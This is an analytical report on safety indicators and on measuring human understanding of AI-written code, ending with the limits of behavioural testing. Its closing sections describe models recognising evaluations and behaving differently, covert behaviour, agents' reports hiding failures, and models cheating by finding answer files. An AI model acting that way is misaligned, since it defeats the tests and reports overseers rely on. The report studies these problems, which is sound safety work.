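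BP's experience suggests that more safety activity does not necessarily bring more safety. The Baker Panel records that between 2001 and 2003 the company introduced new standards for process safety and risk assessment. It also paid more attention to overdue inspections and to whether staff had completed their assigned safety actions. Yet escapes of material at its Texas City refinery rose by 52% between 2002 and 2004. Some of the rise may be due to better reporting, because BP was also monitoring these escapes more closely. Even so, the extra activity produced no visible improvement, and there was an explosion at the refinery in 2005.

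Process indicators may still be useful. Researchers can't easily test their link to explosions because explosions are rare, and the overdue-inspection figures they would need are mostly in Tiers 3 and 4, which companies define differently and don't publish.

It is easier to test whether an indicator predicts equipment failures than whether it predicts major accidents. A refinery has few explosions but may have hundreds of worn parts, so it can find out whether late inspections lead to more equipment failures. In *Predicting major accidents in the process industry based on the barrier status*, Schmitz, Swuste and colleagues took a similar approach at a company that makes ammonia, looking for indicators in the condition of the barriers that should stop particular accident scenarios. Even if such an indicator predicts that a barrier will fail, someone still has to show that the barrier matters,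 but an engineer can often do this from the plant's design, without waiting for an explosion.

### Five tests

Together, these sources suggest five tests that a process indicator should pass, though none of them sets out the list in this form.

| Test | Where it comes from | An indicator that fails |
|---|---|---|
| It has a stated causal path to a named hazard | HSE | BP's injury rate, as a measure of explosion risk |
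| It has a demonstrated correlation with outcomes | Swuste and colleagues | The number of safety meetings |
| It gives an early and frequent signal | HSE on "early", Hopkins on "frequent" | Explosions at a single refinery |
| It resists manipulation | Hopkins | The number of people trained |
| It has a threshold with a required response | HSE | Escapes of material at Texas City, as BP used them |

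The oven temperature at the patty plant passes all five tests. Laboratories can confirm that heat kills Salmonella, staff take readings often enough to catch a problem before the meat leaves the plant, and a low reading triggers a corrective action. Staff would have to lie to record a false temperature.

Few indicators of management or training do as well. The causal path is the easiest test to apply, because the firm only has to write down which accident it is worried about, which control should prevent it and how the indicator would show that the control was failing. BP's injury rate would have failed this test. But a plausible path can still be wrong. Esso could have argued that trained operators prevent explosions, and its operators might have prevented one if their training had covered the loss of lean oil.

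Hardly any indicator passes the second test if "outcomes" means disasters. A regulator that insisted on this would have no process indicators for the hazards where it needs them most. A more reasonable test would require a correlation with closer and more common events, such as alarms that fail in use. Until someone has shown that correlation for an indicator, a good score is weak evidence of safety, though a bad one is still a good reason to investigate.

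Hopkins explains why indicators of activity are easy to manipulate. Managers who are rewarded for the number of people they train can shorten the course and train more people. They don't have to falsify anything, and they may believe the shorter course is good enough. Similarly, if a firm counts how many audit recommendations its staff have dealt with, they can deal with each one less thoroughly. A count of equipment failures is harder to improve without fixing the equipment or lying, but it still needs careful definitions. For example, the Baker Panel's definition of a fire covered a short circuit in a 120-volt switch but left out a fire in an office rubbish bin.

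The tests can also conflict. Measures of activity usually give the earliest signal, but they are the furthest from the accident and the easiest to inflate. A threshold makes people act on an indicator, but if crossing it leads to a fine or a smaller bonus, they also have a reason to improve the number without improving safety. Hopkins therefore advises firms to be extremely careful about tying pay to measures of safety activity. When such a measure gets worse, he says, managers should first find out why, because staff may have lacked the resources to do the work.

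## Can human understanding of AI-built systems be measured?

Researchers can measure how well one person understands a small program. In three experiments published in 2026, people who had AI help did worse on tests of understanding than people who wrote more of the code themselves. A regulator would want to know how well a whole team understands a large system, but no one has yet validated a way to measure that.

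The most direct method is to test people. An examiner can ask questions about the code, have people explain it aloud, or give them a task that is hard to do without understanding it, such as finding a bug or adding a feature. Asking people to rate their own understanding takes less effort. Comprehension proxies take even less, because software can collect them automatically. They include who wrote each file, how often colleagues review each other's changes and how many comments they leave.

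### Testing people on code that AI wrote

In Shen and Tamkin's experiment with 52 participants, programmers with AI help learned less about a new programming library. According to later summaries, those who left the coding to the assistant did especially badly on the quiz, and the assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average. But the quiz tested knowledge of the library, which a programmer could use on any project, whereas staff at an AI developer need to understand the particular code they are responsible for.

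In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested this with 54 computer science students, who had 50 minutes to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt most of the code themselves. The students then took a test they hadn't been told about, answering 12 questions about their own code while seeing only the extracts included in the questions.

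| Question | Agent users' score | Chatbot users' score |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these functions, page elements and style rules are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What does this piece of code do? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

The agent users had built the game faster and more accurately, but their overall comprehension score was more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, which researchers conventionally call a large difference.

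The size of the gap depends heavily on the question. Agent users did little better than guessing when asked which of two snippets was their own code, but both snippets did the same thing, so this question mainly tested memory. The groups were almost equal on the question about changing the code, which is the closest to what an overseer needs to know. Balepur and colleagues suggest that this question may have been too easy, or that agent users may have learned how the website behaved without learning how the code worked. The 23-point gap on the question about what a piece of code does is the best evidence in the table that agent users understood less.

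Next, all the students had 20 minutes to add features to their game, such as a reset button, with help only from the chatbot. The two groups did about equally well. A statistical model suggests that two effects cancelled out, because the agent users started with better code, which helped them by about 18 percentage points, but understood it less, which set them back by about 20. This isn't proof, since the students who understood their code better may also have differed in other ways. Still, students with higher comprehension scores did better at adding features even after the analysis accounted for the quality of their first version.

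The quality of the code didn't show who understood it. Among students who used agents, weak programmers built the first version as accurately as strong programmers but scored lower on the questions.

### Finding planted mistakes

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) studied 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java code alone and another with an AI chat tool, and only read the description of a third task. The experimenter then planted mistakes in the participants' code and in a ready-made solution to the third task. A typical mistake was a number off by one or a reversed condition.

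Participants found 88.5% of the mistakes in code they had written alone, 80% in code they had produced with AI and 66.9% in code they had never seen. Adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the average time per mistake was 32.5 seconds for their own code, 41.6 seconds for the AI-assisted code and 87.2 seconds for the unseen code.

So people who prompt an AI and correct its output learn a good deal about the result. Their results on the AI-assisted code were closer to those on their own code than to those on a stranger's, and the difference from their own code was barely statistically significant. The AI tool saved about ten minutes of programming, while the search for mistakes took only 30 seconds longer. For a task this small, that looks worthwhile if the extra missed mistakes are harmless, but at an AI developer they might not be.

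All the code had passed the experimenters' tests before they planted the mistakes, so passing tests didn't show how well its author understood it. Ten participants admitted checking the AI's code only superficially, and one summed up the approach as "tests pass, zap, done".

Finding mistakes is closer to an overseer's job than recognising a snippet, but it also depends on memory. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the mistakes they found in their own work and 34% of those they found in the AI-assisted work. Some of the advantage of writing code yourself might therefore disappear after a few months, when people no longer remember the exact wording. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate memory from comprehension.

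They also describe two smaller experiments with less clear results. Qiao and colleagues found that an AI assistant helped 15 participants work on existing code but did not improve their understanding of it. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI, but their 21 participants were too few to rule out a moderate difference.

None of this research resembles work at a frontier developer, where one person may direct many agents on a system that no individual could write. The studies also used much weaker models than today's. A better model might leave people with less to correct, and so less reason to read the code. But it might also write code that is closer to what they expect and easier to follow.

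### Testing people by asking them to explain

For a large system, an oral examination may be more practical than a quiz. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits based on this idea, but nobody has yet tried one at an AI company. They illustrate the idea with a fictional case that Claude drafted and they edited.

In the example, a team has built software that trains many versions of a model and automatically passes on the one with the best score. The team leader describes the design fluently. When an auditor asks what happens to a training run that stops early, he says the software excludes it. In fact, the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so the software could pass on a model from a failed run. Nobody on the team knows whether this has happened.

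A multiple-choice question about the design would not have revealed this, because the leader knew the design. The auditor found the problem by asking a follow-up question and then requesting the code. Questioning like this requires an examiner who understands the system nearly as well as the team should, and two such examiners might grade the same answer differently.

### Do people know what they don't understand?

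If self-ratings were reliable, a developer could survey its staff instead of testing them. In both experiments, people who rated themselves higher tended to do better on the tests. Among the students Balepur and colleagues tested, self-ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in comprehension scores. That third includes the difference between the agent and chatbot groups, so ratings may be less useful for comparing people who work in the same way.

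In the Java experiment, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 5 before they knew they would have to look for mistakes. Each additional point was associated with about 20% less time per mistake. But 18 of the 33 people with usable ratings gave the same score to their own code and the AI-assisted code, and three rated the AI-assisted code higher. All 33 agreed in interviews that they generally understand AI-generated code less well than their own. So many people recognised the problem in general but not in the code they had just produced.

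*The Substrate Collapse* (Wheeler, 2026) cites a METR trial in which experienced developers worked about 19% slower with early-2025 AI tools but believed they were about 20% faster. People may judge their understanding more accurately than they judge their speed.

People who know about a gap in their understanding don't necessarily close it, either. The agent users in the web game experiment reported weaker understanding than the chatbot users but still preferred the agent. One of them rarely reviewed the agent's changes despite thinking that this would be "detrimental in the long run".

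These ratings also had no consequences for the people who gave them. Esso's operators at Longford, by contrast, found it hard to tell their trainer that they didn't understand. An anonymous survey might still help a developer decide which components to examine, but few engineers would give a low rating if it could stop a project.

### Does writing code still show that someone understands it?

Managers have long estimated who understands a project's code from its version history, which records who changed each line. This was reasonable when programmers wrote the code themselves, because they usually had to work out what it should do. One measure based on this history is the truck factor, the smallest number of programmers whose departure would cripple a project. In 2016 Avelino and colleagues found that about two-thirds of 133 popular projects had a truck factor of two or less.

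Wheeler argues that AI has made such measures meaningless. When an agent writes a module and a person accepts it, that person can get credit in the history whether they studied the code, skimmed it or never opened it. A project might have a truck factor of ten even though none of the ten people could explain how it works. Wheeler also rejects fixes such as giving more credit for careful reviews or less for code written by agents, arguing that the history contains no record of who understood the code, so no weighting can recover that information.

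The criticism of the unadjusted truck factor is convincing, but the claim that no adjustment can help is too strong. Authorship can still be weak evidence of understanding even if some authors understand nothing. In the Java experiment, people found mistakes about twice as fast in code they had produced with AI as in code they had never seen. An exploratory analysis also linked keeping more of the AI's code to slower searches. The share of code that came from AI may therefore be some indication of understanding. But each participant had worked on a single short method until it passed a set of tests, which is far more involvement than merging thousands of lines from an agent.

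Wheeler would replace these measures with evidence of what people can do. Someone who understands a system should be able to predict what it will do with new input, find the right place to make a change, distinguish essential from incidental behaviour, and explain why the designers made a particular choice. Researchers have validated ways of measuring one person's understanding of a piece of code, but according to Wheeler, nothing comparable exists for a team's understanding of a whole system.

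Individual scores are hard to combine into a measure of a team's understanding. Suppose ten engineers each answer 80% of the questions about a system correctly. If they all fail on the same component, nobody understands it, but if they fail on different ones, the team may understand every component. The average is 80% in both cases. A useful team measure would have to show which components nobody can explain and whether anyone understands how the components affect each other.

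Research on learning has a similar problem. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can measure whether people gain new abilities, but only on a small scale. The usage data that AI companies collect covers far more people but doesn't show what they learn.

Wheeler predicts that if a system has a healthy truck factor but its staff understand little of it, they should have trouble resolving incidents that the truck factor didn't predict. Testing this could settle part of the argument, but a proper test requires a way to measure the team's understanding.

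### What has happened to code review?

Code review is another possible proxy, because a reviewer usually has to understand a change to criticise it. Bodkin and colleagues examined changes to AI software on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and review each other's work. They studied 2,135 repositories, or collections of code, from 224 organisations, and compared the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026.

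Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter had risen by 183% by the end. At least 17% of all proposed changes in the last quarter showed traces of AI, such as a label added by a coding tool. The true share must be higher, because some tools leave no label and some ways of merging code remove it.

At least one person other than the author still reviewed about 80% of changes with no detected AI use, about the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the researchers give more weight to repositories with more core contributors. In June 2026 the weighted rates were 78.1% and 78.2%.

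An example shows how weighting can do this. Suppose two programmers accept 900 AI-assisted changes to their repository and review 60% of them, while 50 programmers accept 100 changes to another repository and review 80%. Counting every change equally gives a review rate of 62%. Weighting each repository by its number of programmers gives about 79%. The weighted figure better describes how the typical programmer works, but any unreviewed change can contain a dangerous flaw, so the unweighted figure matters more for risk.

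Review was much rarer for the 42 accounts that merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed roughly half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026. In repositories that were active throughout, the June figure was 44%, so much of the apparent fall came from repositories entering or leaving the sample. The researchers identified these accounts by volume alone and didn't check how many of their changes AI had written.

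The rate of review comments fell more clearly, from 3.96 per thousand lines of code in early 2024 to 1.44 for AI-assisted changes and 1.82 for other changes by June 2026. These later rates are 36% and 46% of the early 2024 rate.

### Do longer changes explain the missing comments?

If a reviewer leaves two comments on a 400-line change and two on an 800-line change, the rate per thousand lines halves even though the number of comments stays the same. The published figures don't separate the effect of larger changes from the effect of fewer comments, but they include enough data to do so. The first two rows below are calculated from that data.

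| For each change that a person reviewed | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in lines | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Average number of comments | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

Longer changes explain most of the fall in the rate. If reviewers had left as many comments on each change as before, the added length alone would have cut the rate to 61% of its early-2024 level for changes without detected AI use, and to 47% for AI-assisted ones. Comments per change also fell by about a quarter, which length can't explain.

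Reviewers left almost the same number of comments on AI-assisted changes as on others. The AI-assisted changes got fewer comments per thousand lines because they were longer, so the data don't show that reviewers put less effort into a change because AI helped write it. But longer changes take more time to understand, so if reviewers spend the same time on an 800-line change as on a 400-line one, they will understand less of the longer one.

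Comments could have fallen even if reviewers were paying as much attention as before. The line counts include files that software generates, which nobody needs to read closely. Automated reviewers may now point out small problems that people used to mention, and the count includes only comments by people. Programmers may also ask an agent about the code instead of asking its author in a comment.

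Bodkin and colleagues call the decline "suggestive of reduced attention" but say that a change in these measures doesn't prove poor understanding, nor does a stable figure prove good understanding. Frontier developers may also work differently from open-source projects. Undetected AI use blurs the comparison between the two groups, but it can't explain why comments fell in both.

The comment rate is also a poor guide to any particular change. Even without the 42 high-volume accounts, only 20% to 26% of merged changes had any comments on specific lines, so a lack of comments doesn't show whether the reviewer understood a change or even read it.

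The researchers suggest that developers could learn more from records of people's conversations with agents. The records could show how precise the instructions were, how often someone questioned the agent's approach and how long they spent inspecting its work. Companies could also check whether the documentation matches the code. Most of these measures need private data, and nobody has tried them.

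The web game experiment offers a little evidence that inspection is worth measuring. The seven students who at some point accepted the agent's edits file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for the six who at some point let edits through without reviewing them. But these groups are tiny, and the more careful students were already better programmers. Measuring documentation looks less promising, because agent users whose code had a larger share of explanatory comments scored lower.

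### Is there a minimum level of understanding?

In *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (2026), Lin and colleagues propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the level of understanding below which human oversight becomes empty. As Bodkin and colleagues describe the proposal, organisations would regularly test people without AI help and take corrective action if those people fell below the threshold. The proposal doesn't specify how to do this at a frontier AI developer.

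No one appears to have located the threshold at which oversight fails. The 2026 experiments compared average scores and weren't designed to find it. Bodkin and colleagues say their proxies provide no clear cut-off.

To look for one, researchers could test engineers on a component and then see how many planted flaws each engineer catches. Suppose those who score 80% on the test catch seven flaws in ten, those who score 60% catch six, and those who score 40% catch one. There would then be a good case for a threshold between 40% and 60%. But if the last group caught five, oversight would be getting gradually worse, with no obvious point at which it became empty. (These numbers are invented.)

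The understanding required would probably vary from task to task. Oertel and colleagues define comprehension relative to what someone is trying to do. Approving a new button takes less understanding than approving a change to the code that scores a model's safety tests, so a single threshold for a whole company would be too strict for some work and too lax for other work.

A regulator could still choose a pass mark without finding a natural threshold. Driving examiners do this, though nobody believes that a driver who misses the mark by one point is suddenly dangerous. But the regulator should present the mark as a judgment about acceptable risk, and would need evidence that people who pass catch more flaws than people who fail.

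### Does more understanding mean fewer defects?

The evidence is mostly old and indirect. In 2013, Bacchelli and Bird reported that reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change. A year later, McIntosh and colleagues studied three open-source software projects and found that participation in code review predicted how many defects appeared after release. Bodkin and colleagues cite both findings to support using review as a proxy for understanding, but they cite no equivalent study of AI-written code.

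The 2014 result may not hold for code written by AI agents. Reviewers could have reduced defects because they understood the code, or because a second person was checking it. Anthropic's automated reviewer can do some of that checking without improving anyone's understanding of the code. Human review could decline without an increase in defects if such tools are good enough, but defects could rise, even if every change is reviewed, when the tools miss the same problems as the agents that wrote the code.

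Wheeler cites some newer data, though none of it measures understanding. The software analytics company Faros reports that incidents per change have tripled and that many more changes now go through without review. Both trends might have the same cause, such as pressure to release software faster. In a large study, Liu and colleagues found that AI assistants were good at tidying code but introduced security problems at nearly twice the rate they fixed them. This makes catching these problems more important, but it doesn't show that people who understand the code would catch them.

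A developer could investigate this with its own records. Chan and colleagues have proposed that companies record, for each past defect, how much human and automated review the faulty code received and how long the defect took to find. If the developer had also tested how well people understood each component before the defects appeared, it could compare the well-understood components with the rest.

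Such a study would need a lot of tests. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of well-understood components develop a serious defect, compared with 20% of poorly understood ones. The formula used earlier for the hospital gives about 196 components in each group, or 392 in total. Bodkin and colleagues expect a pair of auditors to conduct about two comprehension audits a week, so one pair would need nearly four years. By then the company would be using very different AI tools. A shorter test would make the study more practical.

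Experiments could produce answers sooner, but suitable volunteers are becoming harder to find. In METR's follow-up to its trial, many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Researchers might instead have to compare ways of using AI, such as accepting an agent's changes all at once or one file at a time.

### How the measures do on the five tests

The previous section's five tests for process indicators separate these measures quite sharply.

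| Test | Direct tests | Self-ratings | Authorship and review proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal path to a named hazard | Plausible for flaws in code | Indirect | Plausible for review, weak for authorship |
| Correlation with outcomes | Shown for small programming tasks | Some, in small experiments | Shown for review before AI agents |
| Early and frequent signal | Early, but usually infrequent | Yes | Yes |
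| Resistance to manipulation | Moderate | Poor | Poor |
| Threshold with a required response | Possible, but nobody has validated one | No | No |

The hazard in this case is a flaw in AI-written training code that gets into a model because nobody notices it. Asking people to find planted mistakes is the most direct test of whether they would notice such a flaw. But the participants in the Java experiment knew there were mistakes to find, and the mistakes were simple and the programs were short. An engineer who approves an agent's work doesn't know whether anything is wrong, and a serious flaw may involve several components that each look correct.

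Direct tests could become much more frequent if software wrote the questions. Balepur and colleagues used an AI model to tailor questions to each student's code, which took a minute or two. They found few errors when they checked the questions. A developer could use a similar system to quiz engineers on a random sample of the changes they approve. Multiple-choice questions would miss some of what an oral examination finds, but a weekly quiz might reveal a decline in a team's understanding long before its next audit. The model that writes the questions should preferably be different from the one that wrote the code.

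Proxies for careful review are easy to manipulate. If a company set a target for comments per thousand lines, reviewers could meet it by remarking on variable names. They could also count a file as inspected after opening it without reading it. Auditors would do better to use these figures to decide where to look, without rewarding anyone for improving them.

Direct tests are harder to game because an engineer who studies the code to pass a test usually understands it better afterwards. In both 2026 experiments on people's own code, participants learned of the test only after they had finished programming. Oertel and colleagues kept the test secret partly because Grinschgl and colleagues had found that relying on a tool barely reduced recall among people who expected a memory test. If engineers knew they could be tested on any change they approved, they might read more carefully from the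 start. But if they knew which change the test would cover, they could approve it without reading it and study it the night before the test, when its flaws might already be in a trained model.

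## Is evidence of AI behaviour enough without human understanding?

Evidence of behaviour is usually enough to detect failures that happen often and show up in tests as they do in use. It can't rule out very rare failures, and it can be badly misleading if the software that runs the tests is faulty. People who understand the code can help with some of these problems, but not with a model that behaves well only when its input looks like a test.

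The argument that comprehension metrics are a distraction has four premises:

- Regulators care about what a model does, not what its engineers know.
- They can find out what it does by testing it.
- Knowing the code doesn't tell anyone how the trained model will behave.
- Time that engineers spend on understanding the code is time they don't spend testing the model.

If all four are true, a comprehension metric for AI reassures people about the wrong hazard, as the injury rate did at BP.

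The premise about what regulators care about is hard to dispute. An engineer's ignorance harms people only if it allows a dangerous model through, so understanding matters only as a means of preventing harm. The other three premises are more doubtful.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors already accept treatments on evidence of results alone. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though how it works is still uncertain. They judge a drug by whether patients who take it do better in a randomised trial than patients who don't.

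Trials have also overturned treatments that doctors thought they understood. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials showed that this belief was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because those people had more cancer and more deaths than the comparison group.

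Some medical ethicists conclude that hospitals should use whichever AI system diagnoses most accurately, even if nobody can explain its answers. Requiring a simpler but less accurate system would leave more patients undiagnosed. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator should run trials of the model and place no requirements on its engineers.

Other ethicists reply that doctors may sometimes get better results from a less accurate system that they can interpret. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* claims, more modestly, that even an approximate explanation can make a doctor and an AI system more accurate together. If so, a trial should measure how the doctor and the system perform together, and its findings would still be evidence of results.

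Defenders of the medical argument want hospitals to use each system only for the task on which researchers have tested it, a condition that general-purpose AI can't easily meet. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia shows why this restriction matters. It correctly ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, but their risk was lower only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who could safely go home would have put patients with asthma in danger. To see this, somebody had to know what the training data recorded, but not how the network combined it.

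Drugs are also easier to test than AI models. A tablet made ten years after a trial has the same ingredients as those tested, whereas a developer may change its model every few weeks. Unlike a drug, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

### What 10,000 clean tests can show

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the tasks people give it, and each test is an independent random draw from those tasks. The chance that the model passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli of NASA used the same expression for a program that receives a stream of inputs in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

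To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of (1 − p) is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were above 3/n, n tests in a row would pass less than 5% of the time. So a tester who sees no failures in n tests can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

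After 10,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the model's failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If people give the model a million tasks a day, it could still fail 300 times a day.

| Clean tests | Daily failures still possible, at a million tasks a day |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 30 |
| 1 million | 3 |
| 3 million | 1 |

The true number of failures may be zero, but the tests can't show that. Whether this matters depends on the kind of failure, since 300 deleted company databases a day would be far more serious than 300 rude answers. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in ten years, the developer would need about 11 billion tests without a failure.

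Three million tests are feasible if each one is a short prompt. If each were instead a task that takes an agent four hours, the tests would need 12 million hours of agent time, enough to occupy all 30,000 agents on Anthropic's busiest internal platform for about 17 days. At ten minutes per result, a person would need around 280 working years to judge them all, so software would have to do almost all of the judging.

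Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, consider reliable testing of multi-step tasks too expensive for most companies that deploy agents. They add that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take. Reviewing only the finished output also misses errors, and an agent's own report may conceal a failure. They therefore want people to supervise agents during the task, but acknowledge that long use of AI weakens the skills this requires.

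### Why testing wasn't enough for aircraft

Aircraft engineers faced the same arithmetic decades earlier. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the usual requirement for civil airliners as less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. That requirement is reasonable for a large fleet. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a system that fails once in a billion hours still has about a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe, and each aircraft has many such systems.

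Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test whether software met a similar target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A single copy of such software would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, on average before it failed. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years. One failure is also too few for a good estimate, so a proper test would take even longer.

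Littlewood and Strigini asked what we can conclude from software that has never failed. For an observer with no prior opinion about the software, they derive a simple formula. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is only 10%. For even odds of a billion more, we would need to have seen a billion already. An observer can start with a more favourable opinion of the system, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that opinion. In one example, someone who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million must already believe in roughly those odds before the test begins.

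Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. In one command and control system, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure less than quadrupled. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers can't simply carry over the confidence they had before the repair. Retraining an AI model changes far more than an ordinary repair does.

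Some engineers hoped to avoid these limits by having separate teams write different versions of the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, two will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, partly, it seems, because some inputs are hard for everybody. An AI developer that uses one model to check another's code should expect the same problem. Two reviewers that each miss 1% of flaws will both miss only 1 in 10,000 if their mistakes are independent, but may both miss nearly 1% if they tend to miss the same ones.

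Testing can be practical for some software. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives only one input a month, and testers can try an input every tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing could reach the one-in-a-billion target. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that where they can, only following a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Bishop writes in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that testing can establish an upper limit on how often software fails dangerously, but in practice the limit isn't low enough for uses such as avionics.

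AI developers have one advantage over the aircraft engineers, which is that they can run thousands of copies of a model at once on different tasks. This lets them measure moderately rare failures quite well, which is enough for many AI products. But they still can't measure the rarest and worst failures, which are the main reason for regulating frontier developers.

### How aviation came to rely on process

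Since nobody could measure such low failure rates, aviation authorities looked at how manufacturers developed the software. The billion-hour requirement excluded software faults, for which manufacturers followed a standard called DO-178B. It classifies software by how much harm its failure could cause and requires more evidence for classes whose failure could do more harm. The evidence includes written requirements, reviews, and tests that engineers can trace back to each requirement.

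For the most critical software, testers also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. The testers would keep the lever pulled and show that the result depends on the wheels, then keep the wheels on the ground and show that it depends on the lever. This is very expensive for a large program, and researchers had not shown how much it improved safety.

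The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) objected to treating this kind of evidence as proof, calling claims of extraordinary dependability based on adherence to a process "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible". Avionics software has an excellent record, but the council's committee thought this was probably due in large part to a culture of meticulous attention to detail and aversion to risk, and that much of the benefit of DO-178B might come from encouraging that culture. A company that adopted the paperwork without the culture might not get the same results.

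Littlewood and Strigini had already put a number on the problem. Suppose a development method has produced n systems, all of them good enough, and we knew nothing about the method beforehand. The chance that the next system will also be good enough is then:

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After ten successes this is 11/12, or about 92%, far short of what an airliner needs. The formula also assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones, and that we know the old ones really succeeded. An AI developer could say that it has always understood its models and that none has caused a disaster, but it has released few models and each differs considerably from the last.

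The National Research Council wanted manufacturers to present a "dependability case", similar to a safety case, that sets out exactly which properties the system has and under what conditions, with evidence that outsiders can assess. Testing is indispensable but usually isn't enough, so the developer also analyses the design to work out what the system can and can't do. Evidence about process is also useful because it can show, for example, that the software in the aircraft is the same software that the engineers tested.

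Analysis requires people who understand the design, so the committee wanted each critical property to depend on one component, or at most a few, small enough for people to analyse at reasonable cost. Nobody can analyse a frontier model this way, because its behaviour depends on a vast number of learned values. But a developer might be able to analyse the software that stops an agent from reaching the internet. If that software works whatever the model does, the developer doesn't need to predict the model's behaviour to know that it can't reach the internet.

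Combining different kinds of evidence helps less than one might hope. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a good record for the method followed by a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) was still asking what regulators should make of intensive, expensive analyses that predict tiny accident rates and are so often wrong.

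### Models that recognise a test

Littlewood and Strigini warn that a test predicts reliability in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of real use. Testers of ordinary software can meet this condition by choosing inputs carefully. That isn't enough for some AI models, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

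In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported that they had tried to train models not to act covertly against people's wishes. Covert behaviour became much rarer in the tests. But the trained models reasoned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this reasoning itself made covert behaviour less likely. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

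Later that month Anthropic described a related experiment on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some cases.

Evaluation awareness can make the rule of three understate how often a model fails. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in them. In the other 1%, and in all real use, it misbehaves on average once in every 100 tasks. Of 10,000 tests, only about 100 measure how the model behaves in real use, and there is a 37% chance that it behaves well in all of those too. The developer would then report that the model fails at most 300 times in a million tasks, when the true figure is 10,000.

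Running more tests of the same kind is inefficient, since 99% of the new ones would be wasted too. Developers can make tests harder to recognise, for instance by copying real tasks as closely as possible. They can also monitor the model in real use, but they would then find a failure only once the model has begun to do something wrong.

Understanding the training code doesn't solve this problem either, because it doesn't show whether the model will treat a particular prompt as a test. Anthropic's experiment relied instead on understanding the patterns inside the trained model, which comprehension audits don't require.

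### Who checks the tests?

Testers have to decide what counts as a failure even when a model hides nothing. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's June 2026 estimates vary with how it scores runs in which the model cheated.

Suppose a model gets 100 tasks, completes 40 honestly, fails 40 and cheats on 20, perhaps by finding the answer file. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers leave those runs out, and 60% if they count them as successes. None of these rates is simply wrong, because a model that finds the answer file has shown some ability, though not the ability the test was meant to measure. Somebody has to understand the task and the run well enough to notice the cheating, then decide what the test is for.

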